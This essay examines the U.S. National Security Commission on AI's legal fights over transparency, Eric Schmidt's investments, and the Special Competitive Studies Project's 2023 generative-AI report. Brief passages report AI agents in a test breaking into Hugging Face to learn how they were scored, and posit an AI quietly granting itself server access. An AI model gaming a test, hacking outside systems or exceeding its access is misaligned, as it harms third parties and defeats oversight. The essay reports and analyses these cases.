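After failing to show that the commission was not an agency, the government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument too. Federal law has two definitions of an agency. The older one covers bodies with real power of their own, such as the power to make binding decisions. Congress added a broader one in 1974, for FOIA alone. The commission could only advise, so it met only the broader definition, and Judge McFadden found nothing to stop such a body from also being an advisory committee. EPIC therefore lost three of its eight claims, which depended on the older definition, but it won the two about meetings and records.

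The government argued as a fallback that FACA exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden found that the commissioners were neither, because their appointments would end when the commission did, and they all had other jobs and met in full only every other month. Their outside jobs, which worried critics, were therefore part of the reason the public could watch them work.

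McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public, and make its records available. The first public meeting took place on 20 July 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). That November, a notice in the Federal Register (2020) invited written comments at any time, which would be open to public inspection. However, FACA allows closed sessions on classified subjects, and the duty to keep records available ended when the commission did.

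The commission released records in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. EPIC (2020) noted that a briefing on best practices for advisory commissions, which the commissioners received in early 2019, had no advice on transparency. EPIC also highlighted an internal report on China that described the consequences of Chinese AI as "draconian" but called mass surveillance a "killer application". In the technology business that phrase means a use that drives demand, so the writer may have been describing the market rather than approving of mass surveillance.

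It is hard to tell whether the open meetings changed the commission's advice. EPIC had complained that the interim report criticized Europe's data protection law and called for more government access to Americans' data. The 2021 report, which the commissioners approved after a series of public meetings, recommended an independent auditor of AI systems, stronger privacy assessments, and a larger role for the federal board that oversees privacy and civil liberties. These recommendations were closer to EPIC's position, but the commissioners had set up a project on responsible and ethical AI before the ruling and might have made them anyway.

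### What Schmidt had to disclose

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Most were indirect, through venture capital firms that he or his family foundation had helped finance. He also invested personally in a few start-ups, including Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight.

CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any law or ethics rule. Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that the investments were still a conflict of interest, though technically a legal one. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had complied with all the disclosure rules. A syndicated story in the Sherbrooke Record adds that Schmidt was an investor in Radical Ventures, a fund that backed the robotics start-up Covariant. The 2021 report named Covariant as one of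 the companies in a position to win the market for industrial robot software. This matters only if Schmidt already had money in the fund when the commissioners wrote that passage.

Schmidt disclosed his investments to the government. After the FOIA ruling, EPIC asked for every financial and ethics disclosure that the commissioners had filed, along with other records. In November 2020, NSCAI (2020) released 59 records and withheld in full another 17, totaling 155 pages. EPIC (2021) learned that Schmidt's disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no longer than 12.

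Part-time federal advisers usually disclose their finances on a confidential form like the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure Report* (2020). Agencies use the form to look for conflicts of interest and may release it only if a law authorizes them to. Senior officials file a public form instead.

The conflict rule is a criminal law that bars federal employees, including temporary advisers, from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Violators can go to prison for up to five years. But under the ethics regulations, broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group of people isn't a particular matter. Choosing a company for an Air Force contract counts as one, while advising Congress to spend more on AI research almost certainly doesn't, even for someone with 50 AI investments. Officials can also waive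 the rule for an advisory committee member if they decide that the need for his services outweighs the conflict. Schmidt could therefore stand to gain from the commission's advice without breaking any rule.

Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised the matter that December in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. She asked ten questions, including whether Schmidt had received a waiver, whether the department had known about Beacon, and whether anyone had advised him to recuse himself or sell. Austin may have been the wrong person to ask about the commission, since Congress had put it outside his department, but he did oversee the Defense Innovation Board, the other panel that Schmidt had chaired. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), one of her bills would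 require agencies to post ethics and recusal information for advisory committees. That information would have answered some of her questions.

Warren also relied on reporting by Protocol, a technology news site. Protocol found that Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA while he was chairman. The firm had also backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million. That figure was a maximum, and the Air Force let dozens of companies compete for work on the same terms. The commission had no power to award contracts.

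Schmidt's own claims were more damaging. Warren quoted his remark that the commission had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion", and that a similar team had done comparable work on secret spending. If he was right, his investments matter more. But the history of the bills suggests the commission had less influence than he claimed, and outsiders can't check his claim about secret spending.

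While the commission was still at work, Fortune (2020) mentioned Eric Schmidt's AI start-ups and his "huge holding" in Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Alphabet shares were probably his largest stake in AI. He had sat on the company's board until June 2019 and advised it until early 2020. It was much harder to find out which smaller companies he partly owned and whether the commission had discussed any of them.

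### Commissioners with ties to government suppliers

Other commissioners besides Schmidt also had a financial interest in what the government bought. Most of the positions in this table come from EPIC's list of members, as of December 2019.

| Commissioner | Outside position | What the organization sold |
|---|---|---|
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Databases and cloud computing |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing, including for the CIA |
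| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft's research labs | Cloud computing and office software |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI at Google Cloud | Cloud computing and AI tools |
| Robert Work | Board member at Raytheon | Missiles and radar |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant at Cypress International | Advice to defense contractors |
| William Mark | Division head at SRI International | Contract research |

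For much of the commission's life, Amazon and Oracle were in court over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which had gone to Microsoft. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021 and in December 2022 divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Each of the four had had an executive on the commission. All four gain when the government moves more of its work to commercial clouds, and the "AI-ready" military that the commissioners wanted would need a lot of computing, though these rivals probably wouldn't have agreed on advice that favored one vendor.

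FACA also calls for advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view and to have safeguards against undue influence by special interests. EPIC's suit was about meetings and records, so McFadden did not have to decide whether the commission met those standards.

### The project's money

The project has no such duties, because FOIA doesn't apply to private organizations and FACA doesn't cover a private group just because officials take its advice. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that FACA did not even cover the American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department routinely consulted about possible federal judges. EPIC called the project a privatized version of the commission, funded by its parent, a family foundation called the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

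Private foundations must publish an annual tax return, which shows their spending and investments. They don't have to publish drafts, minutes or their directors' holdings. The project's 52 staff would cost roughly $10 million a year, assuming $200,000 each for pay and overheads. That is as much as Congress originally gave the commission in total, and it doesn't include the cost of the project's events.

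Companies help pay for those events. The Guardian reported that Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military, was the lead sponsor of the project's first AI expo, in May 2024. Goldman (2025) covered the following year's expo for Fortune and found technology executives, uniformed Army officers and politicians in a crowded convention center with drones flying overhead. Such expos let contractors meet their customers. Through sponsorship, the project receives money from firms that benefit if the military buys more AI, though this doesn't show that a company influenced the project's reports.

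### Schmidt's businesses since 2021

In May 2021, two months after the final report and five months before the commission closed, Schmidt invested in the first funding round of Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff who wanted to focus on safety. It is hard to infer his views from this investment, because Anthropic worked on the risk of losing control of AI but would also profit from its faster adoption.

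Schmidt reported "numerous investments", some through funds that other people managed, on a witness form he submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2023). He was a director, officer or adviser of companies including Hillspire, which manages his family's money; SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology; Civis Analytics, a data company; and Rebellion Defense. He listed the project among the charities he helped direct. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites a count of at least 57 AI companies backed by his own venture funds or by others in which he had a stake.

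Eric Schmidt has gone from investing in defense companies to running one. By early 2024 he was developing attack drones for Ukraine through his company White Stork. In July 2025 Swift Beat, another of his drone companies, agreed with the Ukrainian government to produce hundreds of thousands of drones. He also took control of the rocket company Relativity Space in March 2025 and became its chief executive. He co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to build data centers and power plants in Texas.

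Schmidt went into the drone business after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it can't explain the report he signed in March 2021, even though the commissioners' opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons fits that business well. The business is a much better reason for caution about what he and the project have said on military drones since then.

### Did the interests shape the advice?

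Many of the commission's proposals, including more research money, faster military purchasing and subsidies for chip plants, would have helped companies that its members owned or worked for. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that Schmidt and his proxies played a major role in the chip legislation and that his network of investments could profit from it. This is evidence of access and possible gain, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad. The chip subsidies also had sponsors in Congress before the commission recommended them.

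The usual defense of these appointments is that few people in 2019 knew how to build large AI systems, and most of them worked for companies. This is a good argument, since a commission of retired officials would probably have known less about what the technology could do and might have written a worse chapter on testing. Still, five of the commissioners came from research institutions, so Congress could have found more members without large corporate employers if it had wanted them. The need for expertise is a reason to appoint somebody who already owns shares in AI companies, but it doesn't justify his buying more while he is chairman or keeping the list of his investments from the public.

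The best evidence that the members' interests didn't decide their advice would be advice that cost them money, and the China recommendations may be an example. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* reports that in 2019, while Schmidt was warning about Chinese AI, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund. That fund fed into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group, according to Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024). The watchdog treats this as hypocrisy. It also slightly weakens the theory that he exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit, because a harder American policy could have hurt the investment. But the money belonged to the foundation and equaled only about a thousandth of Schmidt's fortune.

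The testing recommendations are a better candidate. More documentation, audits and retesting would raise costs for every vendor, and Horvitz helped write the recommendations while working for one of the largest. But big companies can absorb these costs more easily than small ones, so they sometimes welcome such rules.

Binding limits on how agencies may use AI would have been a clearer test of commercial influence, since they could have cost the members' companies sales. EPIC asked for such limits, but the commissioners recommended a task force to consider them. One would expect this if commercial interests had shaped the advice, but also if the commissioners were following Congress's instruction to advance AI.

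Few independent experts are available to compare with the commission. Fortune quoted a fellow at the think tank CNAS who wanted $25 billion a year for AI research by 2025, close to the commission's figure. But CNAS takes donations from technology and defense companies, so the fellow's agreement is weak support for that figure.

Using commission papers such as Schmidt's 38-page form and the drafts of the 2021 report, a researcher could check how often companies he partly owned appear in the text, whether their competitors got similar treatment, and whether he stayed out of those discussions. One favorable mention among more than 50 investments could easily be a coincidence, but ten would be much harder to explain, especially if comparable companies in which he had no stake were missing.

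## How the 2023 report described generative AI

The project chose its own subjects, so its 2023 report is better evidence of what Schmidt, Bajraktari and their staff cared about than the commission's report is. They treated generative AI mainly as a contest with China that the United States was winning but could still lose. They also described several dangers, some at length, but were vague about loss of control.

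### The task force

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the project formed a task force on generative AI, which met three times. Andrew Moore, the former commissioner, chaired it with Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. SCSP credits the two men with bringing in researchers and some of the major companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time), but doesn't name the companies in the acknowledgements. The members were supposed to suggest how governments, businesses and universities should handle the effects of generative AI on national competitiveness, while also addressing ethical concerns and risks.

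Inviting these companies made sense because few outsiders in early 2023 knew what the newest models could do. But the companies also sold the models. The report urged the government to use far more of them, and readers can't tell which of its suggestions came from a company.

The project's staff wrote the report with some help from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They used these tools to summarize research, find examples and look for counterarguments, and said that people had closely reviewed any text, sources or numbers the tools produced.

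A little under a third of the report assesses the technology and China's position. The rest is six memos to the president and Congress on innovation, governance, the economy, foreign policy, defense and intelligence. The project released the memos separately in early September. SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Generative AI Governance and Foreign Policy Memos* (2023) gave 12 September as the date for the whole report, the day before Senator Chuck Schumer's first AI forum for senators.

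### Competition as the organizing principle

In the preface, Schmidt and Bajraktari call competition the project's "organizing principle". In SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Fall Report*, Bajraktari repeated their main claim that the rivalry between the United States and China is the defining feature of world politics today.

The Special Competitive Studies Project offered two principles for American policy. Leadership in generative AI should be a national security priority, and the United States must win the "platforms competition" to stay prosperous. Platforms are the networks, software and AI services through which people deal with machines, businesses and each other. The last two of the commission's seven principles from 2019 were about dependable systems and the rule of law, and the project's list has no equivalent of either.

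The report addresses safety in its two objectives. One is for the United States and its allies to lead in AI and set the rules for it. The other is to avoid a destabilizing arms race through talks, shared norms and enforceable rules on AI weapons.

These objectives are in tension. In one sentence about China, SCSP wrote that the United States wanted to avoid an arms race and that its military wasn't moving urgently enough to keep up. A country can pursue both objectives, as the United States did when it built missiles and negotiated limits on them with the Soviet Union. Those treaties limited American missiles too, but SCSP's statement of its objectives doesn't mention anything the United States should give up.

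The project suggested that a race would be destabilizing if governments used coercion to develop or protect their lead. American export controls on chips arguably fit that description. Yet the same report describes China's dependence on American chips as a potential choke point and counts it as one of America's advantages.

The innovation memo explains why being first should matter so much. Its authors described a "flywheel" with four stages:

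1. People combine generative AI with other fields, such as biotechnology and energy, to make new products.
2. The products show the public what AI can do.
3. Companies and governments change their plans to take advantage of it.
4. Their money and attention improve the chips, algorithms, data and talent behind generative AI, and the cycle starts again with better models.

The 2023 report concluded that the nations that first used generative AI to out-innovate their rivals were unlikely to be caught. But the project's own assessment of the technology predicts that most capabilities will spread quickly to many actors, and that even the most advanced will eventually spread through open release or leaks. It's hard to see how a country could keep its lead if everyone else soon has its models. The best reply is that the skill of using the models might not spread with them, so a country that reorganized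 its laboratories and factories around AI could stay ahead. That is possible, but it supports using AI well and gives little reason to rush the development of the next model.

### Three classes of threat

The project sorted the dangers of generative AI into great-power rivalry, misuse and misalignment.

On rivalry, SCSP saw the main danger as China using generative AI to shift the global balance of power. It recommended that the United States adopt the technology faster across its economy and defense industry. It mentioned the possibility of an unrestrained arms race in one sentence at the end.

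The report's definition of misuse covered fraud, market manipulation and cyberattacks. It also covered harm people cause themselves or others because they don't understand a tool's limits, and wider harms to society such as discrimination. The report warned that terrorists or governments with secret weapons programs might use generative AI to design lethal biological agents, including for assassination or ethnic cleansing. It also warned that as more laboratories took up synthetic biology, some would be careless and might accidentally release something dangerous.

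SCSP defined misalignment as "discrepancies between the user's intentions and the content the AI model generates". It listed three forms: producing biased or harmful content, stating something false, and missing context that would be obvious to a person.

The project's definition of misalignment is mostly about reliability, which is a much smaller problem than loss of control. Suppose a company asks an AI system to write a program. If the program has a bug, the output differs from what the company wanted, and somebody will probably notice and fix it. But suppose the program works perfectly and the system has also given itself hidden access to the company's servers for its own purposes. Checking the output would not reveal this, and because the company got the content it asked for, there may be no misalignment by the project's definition. People who worry about loss of control have this second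 case in mind.

Defining misalignment by the user's intentions also has an odd result when the user is malicious. If a terrorist asks for instructions for making nerve gas, the model's refusal, rather than its compliance, would count as misalignment because the content differs from what the user intended.

A definition based on content was natural in 2023, when most people used chatbots that only wrote text, but the project's staff also predicted clusters of AI systems that would interact to pursue specific goals. The intelligence memo describes a future in which machines direct operations and make decisions, "acting as semi-independent actors," and a footnote on AI agents cites a paper about control.

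In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they hadn't misunderstood the context. The 2023 definition comes closest to covering such a case in a passing reference to "activities with undesired consequences", which it attributes to a failure to understand context.

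The foreign policy memo has a better definition of misalignment, which includes AI systems that diverge from human intentions "or control". It also called for international experts to study the risk of systems escaping human control. However, its example is an early warning system that mistakes an unusual pattern for an attack. Such a false alarm could start a war, but the commission had already discussed that kind of error in 2021, and a system can make it without having any goals of its own.

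### The warning about elections

SCSP called disinformation the most immediate threat from generative AI. More than a billion people were due to vote in 2024, and the project expected troll farms to produce convincing fake text, audio and video more cheaply than before. It ranked protecting elections as the most urgent of its governance proposals.

The intelligence memo's main example should have raised some doubts, because it showed that fakes had become cheap to make but that getting people to watch them was still hard. A pro-Chinese network that researchers call Spamouflage had made videos with computer-generated presenters for an invented channel, Wolf News. The presenters were realistic enough to fool experts at first, but none of the videos had more than 300 views when researchers exposed them in February 2023.

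Fakes did appear in 2024. In January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Yet the studies published afterwards found much less harm than the project had feared:

- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result.
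- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Meta had an interest in a low number, and the figure leaves out whatever the fact-checkers missed.
- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. In half of them nobody had meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

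The project had qualified its warning, writing that the threat would be severe without countermeasures. Technology companies took some countermeasures, and it is hard to know how much these helped. But the low counts are more consistent with the Wolf News example than with the warning.

Later research suggests that conversation may be a bigger danger than fake video. In June 2026, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Secret persuasion seems much weaker. In an experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published in November 2026, a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy for eight weeks and moved them by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

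### AGI and Einstein's letter

The assessment had a separate passage on AGI, headed "A Warning", which said that AGI was looming and that the nation had to be prepared. It based this on a paper by Microsoft researchers, who saw early signs of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor at the time.

The writers then compared the moment to August 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the atom. They said that AI, like atomic energy, brought enormous potential and grave risks. For the risks, they mentioned profound questions about consciousness, morality and what it means to be human, and challenges that "demand careful consideration". They didn't describe how AGI might hurt anyone, and they ended the passage without recommending anything.

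Einstein's letter was much more specific. It said that a chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible and could lead to a new type of bomb. One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. The letter asked Roosevelt to keep in regular touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help speed up the experiments. It also said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

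The comparison also supports the case for racing. Einstein and Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted most of the letter, feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so they proposed faster American research. They weren't worried that its makers would lose control of it. Germany turned out to be far from having a bomb, and Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake. The same history could support an argument for getting better intelligence about a rival before starting a race, but the project didn't make that argument.

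Elsewhere in the report, the prospect of AGI does lead to recommendations, mostly to move faster. In the executive summary, SCSP wrote that as AGI came into view, the country had to seize the moment and lead, without "irrational fears" or paralysis from trying to eliminate every risk. In the defense memo, SCSP mentions that generative AI might lead to AGI and superintelligence, then immediately recommends three ways for the Pentagon to adopt more AI. The only proposal that treats advanced AI as something that might need restraining is the foreign policy memo's call for a study of systems escaping human control.

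In May 2023, the leaders of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In one sentence, the innovation memo cites news coverage of the statement and argues that if the risks are that large, the United States needs a new sense of national purpose "to drive next-generation innovation". People who signed because they feared AI might escape control are unlikely to have expected that conclusion. However, one of the projects the memo proposes is a round-the-clock national system for detecting and responding to biological threats, which would be useful against misuse of AI.

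The project also predicted that "extremely powerful and strategic capabilities" could arrive within five years, if not sooner. It didn't define those capabilities, so the forecast is hard to disprove, but it already looks right with almost two years left. In 2023 the project was impressed that AI could answer university-level mathematics questions. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The project's warning that AI would strengthen cyberattacks has also come true. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the work.

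The short-term predictions were less accurate. The intelligence memo says that versions of GPT-4 with "much greater capability" were due by the end of 2023. OpenAI released a cheaper and somewhat better version that November, but did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

### American and Chinese models

The project thought the United States was ahead in generative AI and gave its reasons in a long comparison. Some of the numbers from that comparison follow.

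| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private money raised by AI start-ups in 2022 | $47 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Share of the internet in the country's main language | Nearly 60% | Less than 2% |
| Data generated in 2018, in zettabytes (trillions of gigabytes) | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Data expected in 2025, in zettabytes | 30.6 | 48.6 |

China was producing more data, but the project thought the shortage of Chinese text online mattered more for training language models. It also expected censorship to slow China down, because a government that fears a chatbot's output will be reluctant to release one. Chinese developers also depended on American chips. By one estimate, Nvidia had as much as 95% of the Chinese market for AI processors.

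In a footnote, SCSP put the leading Chinese developers "at least a few months behind". That estimate still looks right more than three years later, as the best Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones. SCSP's explanations for the gap, a shortage of Chinese text and censorship, have held up less well. Chinese companies narrowed the gap in measured quality despite the shortage, partly because they could also train on English, as the project had noted, and censorship didn't stop them from releasing models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a freely downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on many tests.

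The point about chips was better. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia processors designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first American export controls.

The project deserves credit for doubting its own reasons. It warned Americans against complacency, recalling that many Western commentators in the 1990s had expected the Chinese Communist Party to struggle to control the internet, which the party instead rebuilt to suit itself. The warning was sound, but it meant that almost any result would have supported the project's advice, because the project could have cited a growing American lead as evidence that the advice was working or a shrinking lead as evidence that it was urgent.

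### Open models

Developers of an open model publish its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run and change it. The project saw real benefits in open models because they let smaller companies compete, keep universities involved in research, and increase the number of experts who can help with governance. It also saw serious dangers. Criminals and rival governments can use open models too, and it seemed possible to strip the safeguards from nearly any of them. Wide access would also make it harder to watch for misalignment over the long term.

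SCSP compared society's existing protections to levees that might not hold against a flood of this size. But it concluded that the spread of open models was "irreversible" and that the government should build resilience instead of "chasing unobtainable controls".

The word "irreversible" is accurate for models that thousands of people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall them. But in 2023 a government could still have stopped a company from publishing the next, more capable model. Of the three key open developers the project listed, Meta and MosaicML were American, so a U.S. rule would have covered them. The third was a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. There were good arguments against such a rule, including the benefits the project had listed, but calling the rule unobtainable avoided weighing them.

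The project's claim is much stronger now because the best open models are Chinese, and an American ban would not affect them. There is a hint of this in one of the report's footnotes, which cites a news story about Alibaba releasing an open model to compete with Meta's. But in 2023 the writers were more worried that Chinese companies would use other people's open models to catch up. That happened too. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's models for military use.

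American policy has so far matched what the project wanted. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor open models without restricting them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them.

### What the military and the spies should adopt

A month before the report came out, the Pentagon had set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. The project's defense memo suggested four priorities for it:

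- **Decisions.** AI would act as a "cognitive co-pilot" in command centers and on weapons platforms, summarizing information and flagging anomalies. It might also help crews plan routes that avoid detection.
- **Operations.** Officers would use AI to plan supplies, budgets and the movement of forces, and to draft possible courses of action.
- **People.** Each military service would create careers in AI and software, and everyone in uniform would learn to write good prompts.
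- **Defense.** The department would prepare for attacks that use AI, and for attacks on its own AI systems.

The memo also proposed creating an experimentation unit, where troops could try out models in a "sandbox" and share what they learned. It called for a new platform that would divide a request into tasks and carry them out, in some cases autonomously, and for a new set of models trained on military language. The department would base these models on a company's existing model because building its own from scratch would be too difficult.

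Some of this would have helped with reliability. Cleared researchers would have been able to inspect the military models, and trying out software with front-line units is a good way to find faults. But the purpose of the experimentation unit was "broader and faster deployment", and the memo sets no test that a model must pass before troops rely on it. In 2021, many of the same people had asked for an entirely new type of testing before the military depended on AI. The defense memo cites the commission's report on talent and on working with allies, but doesn't repeat that request.

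The Pentagon has since adopted commercial models on a large scale. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

The intelligence memo was more ambitious, calling on the 18 intelligence agencies to bring generative AI into everyday use within two years. They would license a leading model, adapt it with their own data and share it wherever possible. A senior official with authority over the agencies' AI budgets would oversee this work. The agencies might also need exemptions from privacy rules, since companies train these models on text from the internet that includes personal information about Americans.

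This memo discusses quality more than the defense memo does. It lists accuracy, verifiable sources and minimal "hallucinations" (false statements that a model generates) among the features that agencies should require. It also calls for common standards for measuring the quality of analysis that a person and a model produce together, and for a directive, by March 2024, on acceptable uses.

But the memo urged the agencies to start before any of this was ready. It acknowledged that they still had to decide which standard would govern their use of AI, but said this shouldn't delay implementation. There is a case for starting early, because people learn a lot about a tool by using it, and an analyst who checks a summary against the original documents takes little risk. The case is weaker for the AI agents that the memo expected to search for information and check it on an analyst's behalf. The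 memo called for analysts to have "an increased willingness to trust" what these agents reported as new or important.

Two years earlier, the commission had warned that people tend to trust machines too much. Under its standard of justified confidence, an analyst should trust an agent more only after the agent has proved reliable at the kind of work it is being given. The intelligence memo recommends training in how to guide agents, but it treats reluctance to trust them mainly as an obstacle, even though the reluctance would be right in some cases.

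## What the project proposed for governing AI in 2023

The project wanted the agencies that already regulate medicine, aviation, finance and other fields to regulate AI in their own fields. It settled on this approach in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and kept it in 2023, when it had to deal with models that don't belong to any one field.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *An American Approach to AI Governance*, a chapter of its 2022 report, sets out four principles. The government should regulate uses of AI by sector, give existing regulators the staff and tools they lack, concentrate on the most consequential uses, and strengthen checks outside government, such as voluntary codes and pressure from civil society. The project's staff favored this approach mainly because the risks of AI depend on where people use it. Facial recognition that unlocks a phone can do far less damage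 than facial recognition that picks out a suspect for the police. The staff therefore wanted rules for particular uses and opposed banning the technology. They thought a single AI regulator would cause "a range of problems and inefficiencies".

They also had a competitive reason for governing AI. They called governance "the under-appreciated factor in technology competition", because weak rules lead to harm and then a public backlash, while heavy ones discourage investment. They suspected that the European Union's planned AI Act would be too heavy. The commission had similarly defended testing as a way to get more AI adopted.

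### Where to put a new authority

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo*, published in June 2023, considers what a new federal body for AI might look like. The body would set the requirements for deciding which uses of AI are highly consequential, and it would review individual AI tools that companies submitted. It could do this work itself or help the sector agencies do it.

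| Location | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A new independent agency | Keeps expertise in one place and sees problems that cross sectors | Costs the most to set up and draws work away from sector agencies |
| An office in an existing agency, such as the Commerce Department | Cheaper and quicker, and can use the host's legal powers | The host's priorities may distort its work |
| An office in the White House | Neutral among agencies | Can't regulate anyone directly |

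All three had a legal problem. Executive departments and independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission can't give each other orders, so some coordination would have to be voluntary.

The staff compared the costs of the options without giving dollar figures. Permanent employees would be expensive but would have the fewest conflicts of interest. Fellows on short postings from companies and universities would cost less, but a fellow might inspect a company's secret product and then go back to work for its competitor. Outside contractors would be cheaper still, but they might not have enough time for difficult reviews. The remaining option was a federally funded research center, a kind of nonprofit that works mainly for the government. Several agencies would share its costs, and companies would pay fees for reviews, but the total might be no lower.

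The project called these options a "menu" and didn't choose among them, but it did state a preference for regulation by sector. The pros and cons it gave also reflect that preference. For example, the staff counted the White House office's inability to regulate as an advantage, because it would leave regulation to the sector agencies. In an earlier one-page draft, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), they had credited an independent agency with more "flexibility and agility" in keeping up with the technology, but they left that point out in June.

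They also didn't settle whether companies would have to submit their tools. They worried that fears about trade secrets would discourage submissions, which suggests that they expected submission to be voluntary. If so, the companies with the riskiest products would have the least reason to take part.

### Election media

The governance memo in the 2023 report lists five actions in order of urgency, starting with election fakes.

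SCSP wanted NIST to bring companies together to agree on a voluntary code for synthetic media before the 2024 elections. It also wanted Congress to put one agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, in charge of warning the public about fakes in federal elections, and to clarify the Federal Election Commission's power over deepfakes.

The project's most forceful proposal was to legally require platforms to support a provenance standard. Under this standard, the software that creates or edits a picture attaches a signed record of what it did, and platforms can show that record to users. This helps honest publishers prove where a picture came from. It is less effective against liars, who can remove the record or use software that never creates one, so users can't conclude much from a missing record.

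Only the voluntary part happened in time. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI in elections, though NIST didn't organize it. Congress didn't appoint a lead agency. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules and said that its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already covered AI. Congress hasn't required provenance labels, but California passed a law in 2025 that requires large platforms to disclose provenance data from January 2027.

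The project had also counted on four existing federal teams that worked against disinformation, at the FBI, the State Department, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. By the end of 2025 the government had closed or cut back all of them. The studies of the 2024 elections suggest that the plan's failure did little damage that year, but the government is now less prepared for a serious disinformation campaign than it was when the project called the problem urgent.

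### Scoring the consequences of AI

The second action was to help regulators find the uses of AI that deserved their attention. The project asked the White House to provide a tool for this, then wrote one itself with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that does a lot of defense work. The project published the tool in November 2023 as the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*.

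A regulator first quickly judges whether a use of AI could plausibly bring large benefits or have large effects on health, safety or rights. If so, it examines harms and benefits in ten paired categories. These cover physical health, emotional health, opportunities such as jobs and housing, money, liberty, privacy, the environment, influence over people's choices, society and democracy, and how well organizations run.

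The framework included benefits deliberately. Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023) reports that the framework's developers thought the draft EU law was too rigid and ignored benefits. Rama Elluru, who led this work at the project, told Axios that failing to get AI's benefits "is actually a big harm in itself". That is true when the benefit is a drug that would save lives, but the framework's list of benefits also includes higher revenue and more effective marketing, which mostly help the company selling the system.

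For each harm, the regulator gives a score from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Four measure severity and four measure likelihood. Benefits have only six factors, because the two about failing to notice a problem and being unable to opt out don't apply. The calculation is:

severity = total of the severity scores / highest possible total

likelihood = total of the likelihood scores / highest possible total

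magnitude = severity × likelihood

The proposal includes no worked example, so here is one with invented scores. Suppose hospitals want to use AI to look for cancer in chest scans, and no doctor will check the scans it clears.

| Factor | Harm: missed cancers | Benefit: earlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (how badly or how much it affects people) | 5 | 5 |
| Scope (how widely people feel it) | 3 | 4 |
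| Duration | 5 | 5 |
| Disproportionality (for the benefit, proportionality) | 3 | 4 |
| Probability | 3 | 4 |
| Frequency | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of detecting the problem in time | 4 | |
| Lack of choice for the people affected | 4 | |

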